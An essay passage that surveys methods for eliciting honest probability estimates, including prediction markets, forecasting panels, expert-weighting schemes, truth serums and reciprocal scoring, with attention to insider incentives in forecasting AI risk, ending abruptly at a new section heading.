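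In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. All these exchanges use real money, so the study can't show whether play money works as well. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports Kalshi's objection that the right measure is calibration. The objection is reasonable, since an exchange whose favourites trade at around 67% should be wrong about a third of the time. An exchange can also raise its success rate by listing questions with safer answers.

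Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't the main finding. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and their daily changes were largely unrelated, although traders on every exchange saw the same news. This suggests that much of the movement came from traders reacting to one another.

### Why play money does so well

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information and to bet more when they are confident, but also gives more influence to people who are rich for other reasons. On a play-money site, people mostly become rich by forecasting well, so the best forecasters gain influence over prices. Some NewsFutures players had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance. Hypermind goes further by refusing to give new play money to people who lose theirs.

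Wealthy traders can distort the price in a real-money market. According to DL News, a French trader known as Théo had $42 million in bets on a Republican win in 2024 and at one point held more than a fifth of the contracts that paid if Trump won. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price would have been about 54% without these bets, and questions why the forecast should depend on how one rich man chose to spend his money. Théo had commissioned private polls, so his bets may also have reflected real information. One economist first suspected manipulation, but withdrew the suggestion after learning who the trader was and why he was betting.

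Play money also works because people enjoy the status of a high public ranking, and small prizes add to this. Unlike play money, real money is subject to taxes and fees and may have better uses, so correcting a small error can be unprofitable. After the 2024 election, for example, PredictIt prices still implied a 7% chance that Kamala Harris would be the next president.

The comparisons are consistent with the idea that real money helps more when information is hard to find. Real money made no difference in football, where newspapers and bookmakers supply plenty of free information, but it improved accuracy on other events in two studies. Neither study measured how much research the traders did, so this explanation is untested. If it is correct, it would be a reason to use real money for questions about unreleased AI models, where most of the useful information is private.

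Real money could also limit the influence of people who bet on an outcome because they want it. On Kalshi in 2024, people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. In data from PredictIt in 2016, 36% of the shares held by registered Democrats favoured Trump, compared with 58% of those held by Republicans. Crane and Strumpf argue that PredictIt's betting limit kept profit-seeking traders from outweighing the partisans. If so, money improves prices by giving more weight to people who follow the evidence, even if others keep betting on their own side.

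### Trading on an AI company's secrets

Markets on AI pay for information that AI companies want their staff to keep secret. In December 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model two days before a deadline that people had been betting on. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four of the accounts that had bet on a release by that date made more than $13,000 between them. Knibbs's *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI had dismissed someone for trading on confidential information. A data company had also flagged 77 suspicious trades around OpenAI events. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes thirteen new accounts that bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious,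 but it doesn't prove that the traders were insiders.

American prosecutors have begun charging people over similar trades elsewhere. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) describes a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by using confidential search data to bet on which celebrities would top Google's annual rankings. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls it the first such case against an employee of a public company. Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (September 2026) covers a case involving an accounting firm. Outside evaluators who test an AI model before its release have a similar opportunity to bet using confidential information.

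An insider's bet can make a price more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason. But the bet also gives the insider an outside stake. An employee who holds contracts that pay $10,000 if a model comes out this month has a reason to understate its dangers, and no realistic payment for accuracy would outweigh that. The company can't adjust for this stake if it doesn't know about the bet.

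Rules on trading company shares don't solve this. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that Anthropic's plan for managing employees' share sales would not cover someone who bets on Kalshi on a model's release date. A ban on such bets would remove the stake if staff obeyed it, but would also keep the best-informed people out of the market. Public prices on AI companies' plans would then mostly reflect outsiders' guesses.

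### Moving the price or changing the event

Those outsiders may guess badly when a few people control the outcome. On 10 October 2026, traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training that month, a decision its leaders could largely make themselves (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Someone with influence over such a decision could bet on it first and then push for the profitable choice. A release date would be even easier to influence, since one engineer might delay the release by asking for another week of tests. The OpenAI and Google cases involve people suspected of using information early, not of changing what happened.

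Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. The people who asked these questions accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for people who opened markets about outside events. An AI company's plans differ from personal goals, but in both cases outsiders lack information that the people in charge have.

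People can also try to move the price without influencing the event. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Luckner cites a laboratory experiment in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, though the other traders knew manipulators were present. However, a group of traders temporarily distorted prices in a market on Sweden's referendum about joining the European Union. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on Manifold in which random trades moved prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders. Many questions about AI risk attract little trading, so a company or campaigner could probably shift the price cheaply.

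*Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses how widely watched prices can change the behaviour they are supposed to predict. For example, suppose an AI accident has a 30% chance if nobody acts and a 5% chance if a regulator steps in, which the regulator will do whenever the price is above 10%. Any price above 10% then lowers the risk to 5%, and any other price leaves it at 30%. No price can match the actual risk, however honest the traders are.

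### Betting on a catastrophe

Real money is least useful for forecasting the worst outcomes. A contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction within ten years is worth nothing even to a buyer who thinks extinction is 90% likely, because the buyer could never collect. Since the seller would never have to pay, people have the same reason to sell whether they are deeply worried or not worried at all.

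The price of a contract on human extinction need not fall to zero either, because betting against extinction ties up money. Someone certain that humanity will survive could buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 after ten years if there has been no extinction. If savings earn 5% a year, that dollar is worth only about 61 cents today, so the person has no reason to pay more than that. The extinction contract could therefore stay as high as 39 cents, implying a 39% chance of extinction, because no one would profit from correcting it. Strijbis and colleagues limited a milder form of this problem by choosing events that would settle within about eight months.

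Paying the worried person in advance solves part of the difficulty. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 now, and the worried person promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. The worried person can enjoy the money before the disaster they expect. But this is also an ordinary loan at about 7% annual interest, so it would appeal to anyone who wants cash now, whatever they believe about AI. The sceptic also has to trust the borrower to repay, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

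Traders can instead bet on events they would survive, such as whether an AI agent will cause a given amount of damage by next year. Those bets can reward honest forecasting of smaller risks. But to estimate the probability of extinction from the prices, someone still has to judge how often such an accident would lead to extinction, and no market can pay them for judging this correctly.

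## Forecasting panels and expert elicitation

Organisers can also ask people for probabilities and score the answers without running a market. This works well when outcomes are known within months. When outcomes are known too late or never, organisers have to score people against something other than the outcome, which can create new reasons to misreport.

### What tournament forecasters receive

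From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes five university groups answering 500 questions, such as which countries would be free of Ebola by a certain date. Volunteers on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, received a gift certificate worth up to about $250 per season, regardless of their accuracy. They could also see their rankings, and the top 2% joined elite teams of "superforecasters" the following season.

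Accuracy therefore brought status and better teammates but almost no money. How much each mattered to the volunteers is unclear. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) assume that forecasters with strong records want to find the truth and care about their reputation among teammates, but they don't measure this. People who spend their free time forecasting for so little pay probably enjoy it, whereas an AI company that surveys all its researchers will also hear from people who don't.

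The best-known experiment within the tournament is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Atanasov and colleagues (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a play-money market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll", alone or in teams, on 261 events over two seasons. Traders were ranked by earnings, and poll forecasters were ranked by Brier score.

Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early on in questions that stayed open for a long time. According to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members, and the weights also reflected how people behaved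 as forecasters.

Recalibration usually means moving an average away from 50%, because people who each hold part of the evidence tend to be too cautious as a group. One simple method is to square the odds, which turns an average of 70% into about 84%. This would also correct much of the error if forecasters had shaded their reports towards 50%, so the accuracy of the final number is weak evidence about whether the individual reports were honest.

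The experiment can't isolate the effect of incentives either, because everyone had a ranking to care about and the most successful method also added teamwork, feedback and statistical weighting. Chang and colleagues' study included unrewarded forecasters, but they also had no training, so their results don't show the effect of incentives alone.

Who makes the forecasts probably matters a great deal. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and finds that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. Penn Today reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%, and that the comparison between polls and markets left superforecasters out. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a follow-up that included them, found that small elite crowds beat larger ordinary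 ones, while markets and polls were statistically tied. Choosing the right people seems to have mattered more than whether they were rewarded through markets or polls.

Some evidence also suggests that people give useful answers when their reward depends on something other than those answers. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had traders state their own probability before each trade. Combining these probabilities with market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so the traders' reports contained information that the prices did not reflect.

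*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a former tournament participant, estimates that it takes around 100 resolved questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project took nine months to get that many. An AI company might find 100 questions about benchmark scores, but not about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### Testing experts before trusting them

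Engineers and risk analysts often need numbers that nobody can check, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt or how a nuclear accident would spread. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from specialists. Roger Cooke's version, the Classical Model, weights each expert's answers by how well they did on a short test beforehand.

The organiser writes roughly ten test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. Each question asks for a quantity, and the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

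The calibration score compares those percentages with what happened. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formula. For each of the four intervals, let *s* be the share of the *N* test questions whose true values fell in it, and *p* the share that should have. The organiser adds up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the intervals and multiplies the sum by 2*N*. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would get a result at least this large by bad luck, so a higher score is better.

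The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organiser sums *p* ln(*p*/*w*) over the intervals, where *p* is the probability assigned to an interval and *w* is the share of the scale it covers, and then averages these sums over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the scale scores zero.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. The organiser chooses the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions.

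Suppose three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Their middle value is always 40, but their ranges differ, and the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | Range from 5% to 95% value | True values in each of the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 to 60 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Carl | 30 to 50 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
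| Ben | 35 to 45 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |

Ben's ranges are a quarter as wide as Ana's, which triples the information score but makes the calibration score about 460 times worse. Cooke intends calibration to dominate, so that experts can't make up for being wrong by sounding precise.

Now suppose the organiser asks how likely a new AI model is to cause a serious accident. Ana says 10%, Carl 30% and Ben 80%. The simple average is 40%, and the weighted average is 14%.

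Cooke proves that, over many test questions, the weights reward honesty: experts maximise their expected score only by giving percentages that match their beliefs. The proof requires the cutoff and applies to an expert's answers as a set. It also assumes far more than ten questions.

A more serious limitation is that the score covers only the test questions. Ana could answer all ten honestly, earn 80% of the weight, and then say 2% about the accident because a higher number would delay a product. This would lower the combined estimate from 14% to under 8%, but would lower a simple average only from 40% to 37%. The method gives the most influence to people who have shown they can report well, and relies on them to keep doing so when the answer affects their interests.

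Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked whether the weights improve predictions. They used 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. For each study, they set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the combined answers on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted answers beat the equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

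The weighted answers outperformed the simple average by a factor of about 3.4 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but by only about 1.4 on held-out questions. On the held-out questions, the weighted answers were less well calibrated than the simple average, but scored better overall because they were about twice as informative. A safety team that mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises might reasonably prefer the simple average.

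Several critics have questioned the method. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The weighted average performed better in 9 of 14 studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that the weighted average had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

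Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions biases the test against the weighted average. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert look better, so the weighted average gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The bias is real, but Cooke invented the method, and the main comparison uses Cooke's own scores. An earlier analysis is more reassuring because it used a simpler measure proposed by Clemen. The weighted average's middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons, though many of these reused the same answers.

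Testing experts seems worthwhile. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. However, all these analyses compare ways of combining the same answers. None compares experts who knew their performance would determine their weight with experts who didn't, so they can't show that the weighting made anyone more honest.

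### Scoring answers that nobody can check

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for rewarding honest answers when the organiser will never learn the truth. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score higher. The score for an answer is ln(actual share/average predicted share), where the average is a geometric mean. People also get points for predicting the shares well.

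Suppose an AI company asks its staff whether a model could cause serious harm. The evidence inside the company is equally likely to be alarming, in which case 60% of staff privately think yes, or mild, in which case 20% do. Someone who thinks yes takes their own opinion as a sign that the evidence is alarming, and expects 50% of colleagues to say yes. Someone who thinks no expects only 33% to say yes.

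If the evidence is alarming and everyone is honest, 60% say yes, although the average prediction of that share is about 43%. Saying yes scores 0.34 in this case and −0.59 if the evidence is mild. A person who thinks yes puts a 75% chance on the alarming case, so they expect to score 0.11 by saying yes and −0.19 by saying no. The same calculation favours saying no for anyone who thinks no.

This method requires a large group of people who start from the same beliefs and expect one another to be honest. If everyone swapped yes and no, they would earn the same scores. Someone with a mistaken belief can also earn as much as someone with a correct one. That is acceptable if the aim is only honesty, but a company might mistake a high score for a sign of accuracy. As with ordinary payments for accuracy, the reward has to be larger than whatever the person gains from a convenient answer.

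The most prominent test is a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, in which more than 2,000 American psychologists reported whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices. The researchers told some respondents that honest answers would increase a donation to charity, the size of which depended on their truth-serum score. With this incentive, the share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of some other common practices rose only slightly, and admissions of one practice did not rise.

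Psychologists had little reason to confess to things they hadn't done, so the higher figures are probably more honest. But the assurance that honesty would be rewarded may have been enough to produce them, whatever the formula. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz later argued that some of the questions were ambiguous, which weakens the survey's conclusions about how common the practices are more than its comparison between groups. The survey also asked people about their own past behaviour, which they knew, whereas a researcher judging a model's danger may have only a vague belief to report.

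Karger and colleagues cite a later study in which the truth serum made answers to large online surveys more honest. They also describe choice-matching, a related method that scores each person using the predictions of others who chose the same answer. If you choose an answer you don't believe, your score depends on the predictions of people who see the world differently from you.

Peer prediction methods score people against one another's answers. The simplest version pays two people more the closer their answers are. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed that this elicits only what the two know in common. An evaluator who had found a dangerous flaw that nobody else knew about would earn the most by leaving it out of their answer.

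### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a version in which the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to be careful and accurate, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

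The groups could also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, only agreement on 500 million is stable.

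Private information is harder to deal with. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth and about being close to the others. If these matter in the proportions *α* and *π*, the best report is

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others)/(*α* + *π*).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a danger at 30%, expects the other group to say 10%, and cares four times as much about the prize for matching that group as about reporting the truth. Their best report is then 14%. Karger and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting expectation, so each expects the others' average to match their own estimate. Under the same condition, Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters stop shading their reports towards the consensus.

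Their practical remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This helps with obscure public information, but not when an employee knows the results of a secret test, because no outsider has any real chance of finding them.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who made ten forecasts about things like oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases at the end of that month. All received $5. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, five people won by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

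The table shows median errors on a scale where the unrewarded group's average is zero and lower numbers are better:

| How the group earned its prizes | Error of middle forecasts | Error of full ranges | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Closeness to outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |

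Both accuracy rewards produced better forecasts than the lottery. The two rewards did equally well on people's middle forecasts, but rewarding closeness to outcomes produced slightly better full ranges. This is one of the few forecasting studies to vary the incentive at random, but the groups also differed in other ways. The rewarded groups could earn an invitation to future competitions as superforecasters, and their instructions stressed accuracy. The instructions for the group not rewarded for accuracy asked for honest opinions, as if talking to friends. The difference in performance probably reflects effort more than honesty, since nobody had an outside stake in questions such as the temperature in Sydney.

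The researchers then used the method on questions that nobody could answer for certain. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers consider this encouraging, but teams that read the same newspapers and models could make the same mistakes.

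The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they show that this concern is serious. The forecasters' median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the official figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused these errors, but it gave forecasters no reason to correct an error they expected the other team to make.

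In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and 7 said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. The reasons people gave included treating their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate (seven people), expecting the other team to be biased (four), and thinking they had information the other team lacked (three). The misreports were modest, but they came from the people the method relies on most, and none of them stood to gain from a particular policy.

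In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting another group's forecasts. Unlike an unscored survey, it gives forecasters a reason to put in effort. But it works best when the other group is clearly trustworthy, and there is little agreement about which group that is on AI risk.

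### Panels on AI

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* shows how widely superforecasters and AI experts can disagree. In an August 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and a halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' median was above 18%.

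Under reciprocal scoring, an expert who believed the probability was 18% would do best to report under 0.5% if the organisers scored experts against the superforecasters. A superforecaster scored against the experts would have the opposite incentive. The reported probabilities would therefore depend largely on which reference group the organisers chose.

The two groups were closer on whether AI progress would speed up. The experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. If AI systems were already outperforming people at month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

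Even these forecasts will be difficult to check. The question measures progress by "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same improvement with older methods. Measuring this would require a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two quite different models are equally valuable. The forecasts about what would follow from a particular advance can't be checked unless the advance happens. METR describes no reward for accuracy and warns that the sample was small and unrepresentative. The institute did compare people's forecasts with their accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which resembles Cooke's test except that the questions were unrelated to the forecasts.

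The institute's larger panel has a clearer reward system, with flat fees and prizes for accuracy. If all 339 experts answered every survey, their fees alone would total $678,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a grant of $1,071,000 over two years towards the project. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which suggests that they take the work seriously.

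Some of the panel's questions will have clear answers by 2030, such as how much American electricity AI will use (the median expert said 7%) and what share of ride-hailing trips will be in driverless cars (20%). At least one question was answered much sooner than most experts expected. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

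Forecasters who said 60% got a Brier score of 0.16 on this question, those below 30% scored worse than 0.49, and those above 81% scored better than 0.04. These scores are useful evidence about who understood the pace of progress, but a single outcome can't establish skill.

Other questions on the panel resolve according to the panelists' own opinions. The 23% that the average expert gave to "rapid progress" came from asking what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030, and the institute reworded its report to make this clear after criticism. An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of panelists will choose it, or because they think there is a 23% chance that all of them will. The question also rewards experts for predicting their colleagues' future opinions, so someone who expects the others to misjudge the situation has an incentive to forecast those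 mistaken opinions.

A prize for accuracy on a long-range question is unlikely to affect how carefully someone answers today, because it comes too late. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when panelists expect AI to outperform the best professionals in nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The survey was the first to repeat one of the panel's earlier questions, which lets the organisers see whether people change their minds as evidence arrives. Regular updating would suggest that panelists are paying attention, although someone who shades every forecast by the same amount would update just as regularly.

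No AI panel appears to have randomly varied how it rewards its members. Outside AI, the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a year-long experiment with academic forecasters, who receive $200 for completing the second six months and another $300 if they finish in the top accuracy tier. An AI panel could run a similar test by offering accuracy prizes to a random half of its members. On questions that resolve within a year, it could then compare the two halves on accuracy and on the gap between members who work for AI companies and members who don't.

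## Economic forecasters, analysts and auditors with something to gain

Volunteers in forecasting tournaments have little to gain from any particular answer, but economists at consulting firms, stock analysts at investment banks and auditors who depend on the companies they inspect often have a stake in what they report, because it can win or lose them clients. Most of these professionals report quantities or verdicts instead of probabilities, and researchers can't check the reports against a known right answer, as they could in an experiment with an urn whose contents they know. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns in the reports that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

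### Economists who want attention

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) try to explain why economists publish forecasts far from the average of their colleagues' forecasts. That average is usually more accurate than any single economist's forecasts, so an economist who cared only about accuracy could copy it. Among 38 firms that regularly sent forecasts to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators, only one beat the newsletter's average between 1977 and 1995.

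Their explanation is publicity. The business press celebrates the economist who came closest last year and rarely mentions who did worst. Suppose fifty economists all believe that growth next year has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. Those who turn out to be right split the publicity. If all fifty say 2%, each can expect less than 1% of it, while someone who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of getting all of it. Economists keep switching until twenty say 2%, ten each say 1% and 3%, and five each say 0% and 4%, when nobody gains by switching again. The newsletter would then show a wide range of forecasts even though all fifty economists believe the same thing.

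Laster and colleagues tested this idea on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 129 firms. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay close to the average forecast, and independent consultants, whose income depends on recognition, to be furthest from it. The industrial companies' forecasts were 0.37 percentage points from the average, and the consultants' were 0.82 points away. Banks, securities firms and firms that build economic models fell in between. Neither the consultants' nor the industrial companies' forecasts were consistently high or low.

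If all these economists had similar data and skill, honest error would not depend on how much their employers valued publicity. But people with unusual opinions may be more likely to start their own firms, and they may sincerely believe their forecasts. Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect, and the type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed.

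Following the same people over time deals with part of this objection. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The study used two decades of year-end forecasts in Business Week by 118 economists and 15 computer models. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), each extra decade of experience moved an economist's growth forecast another 0.22 percentage points from the average. Most of the change came from eleven people who founded consulting firms under their own names during the period, while those who stayed with one employer changed little.

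These eleven economists' forecasts became more extreme after they founded firms, which gave them a new reason to seek attention. The change is hard to explain as ordinary error, because experience should make people better at forecasting, or at least no worse. Still, the group is small, and growing confidence in their own judgement may have led them both to leave safe jobs and to make bolder forecasts.

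The economists in these studies gained from being noticed, whatever they predicted. Takatoshi Ito studied people who gained from a particular outcome, as an AI company's staff are more likely to do. According to Laster and colleagues, Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts were biased towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer, but could not tell whether the bias was deliberate. Laster and colleagues found no such bias in the growth forecasts they studied. Their test was weak, though, because their sample had no clear division between firms that gain from strong growth and firms that don't. With exchange rates, the division is clearer because exporters and importers have opposing interests.

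### How much weight forecasters give their own evidence

In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013) estimated the size of the exaggeration from Business Week forecasts for 1972 to 2004. They assumed that all the economists started from a shared expectation and that each also had some private evidence. An honest economist gives this evidence more weight the more reliable it is. If forecasts vary a lot between economists but follow actual growth only loosely, the evidence can't be very reliable, so the researchers could work out how much weight it deserved by comparing the forecasts with actual growth.

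An honest forecast would have given an economist's private evidence a weight of about 13%, but the economists gave it about 27%. For example, if the shared expectation was 3% growth and an economist's evidence pointed to 8%, an honest forecast would have been about 3.7%. The estimates imply a published forecast of about 4.3%.

In theory, economists who want a reputation for good information should shade their forecasts towards the consensus, and those competing to be the most accurate should exaggerate how far they differ from it. The estimates suggest that competition had far more influence. But Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same numbers, since people who overrate their own evidence give it too much weight even when they report exactly what they believe. The calculation also treats each year's growth as unrelated to the year before, and would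 overstate the exaggeration if the economists started from different expectations. Some of the data came from Lamont, so this isn't wholly independent evidence.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tried to separate overconfidence from strategy using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. When forecasters raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of the new number, which means they had overreacted. They had also given too little weight to the previous survey's published average. They therefore seem to have relied too much on private evidence and too little on public information.

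Gemmi and Valchev then looked at forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers rather than for publicity, and which stay confidential for about five years. These showed neither overreaction to private evidence nor neglect of public evidence. In the public survey, forecasters also neglected the average of other people's forecasts more than they neglected the latest official figures. Both are public information, but only the average shows what other forecasters predict, so someone who wants to stand out has a particular reason to move away from it.

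These tests favour strategy over simple overconfidence as the explanation, but they aren't conclusive. The central bank's staff work as a team with unusual resources, so they may just be better at weighing evidence. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, also found that individual forecasters typically overreact, and theirs is one of the accounts that treat this as a sincere mistake. Eva and Winkler question whether many of the patterns are real. They found that regressions showing bias in past forecasts often failed to predict later errors, although a consistent bias in interest-rate forecasts held up in their tests.

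If the strategic explanation is right, exaggeration can make the average forecast more accurate. Suppose a hundred economists share an expectation of 2% growth, and each also has unreliable private evidence that on average points, correctly, to 4%. Honest forecasts might average 3%, because each gives weight to the shared expectation. If everyone exaggerates a little, the average might be 3.2%. For American growth, Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average of honest forecasts would have had a mean squared error almost 50% higher than the average of the published ones. They also estimate that honest forecasts would have varied less than half as much across forecasters. An organisation that wants one number from a panel on AI may benefit from exaggeration, but it will overestimate how much the panellists disagree.

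### Signed and anonymous forecasts

Business Week and Blue Chip publish forecasters' names, but the Philadelphia survey doesn't. If economists exaggerate to get publicity, they should have no reason to do so in the Philadelphia survey.

The comparisons give mixed results. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's analysis on the anonymous survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. This would be expected if anonymity removed the reward for bold forecasts, but Stark attributes the contrast to a difference in method between the surveys and proposes a more general theory that fits both. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied even more in the anonymous survey than in Business Week, though they should have varied less if publicity had been the only reason to stray from the average.

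One likely reason for the muddle is that the anonymous forecasts often aren't separate from the published ones. People in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the number they have already prepared for publication. Making a second forecast takes work, and the survey's editor might notice if the two differed. Gemmi and Valchev cite a similar survey by the European Central Bank. When the bank asked its panellists in 2013 what they submitted, 18% said they made a new forecast and 82% said they sent their latest available one. In 2008, fewer than 10% had made a new one.

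An AI company could run into the same problem. Suppose an employee tells a meeting on Monday that a model has a 5% chance of crossing a danger threshold, and on Friday gets an anonymous form with the same question. The easiest answer is 5%, whatever the employee believes. If signed and anonymous answers match, the company might conclude that nobody was shading, even if people had copied their shaded answers onto the form. It would learn more by sending the form before the meeting.

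### Chances of rain

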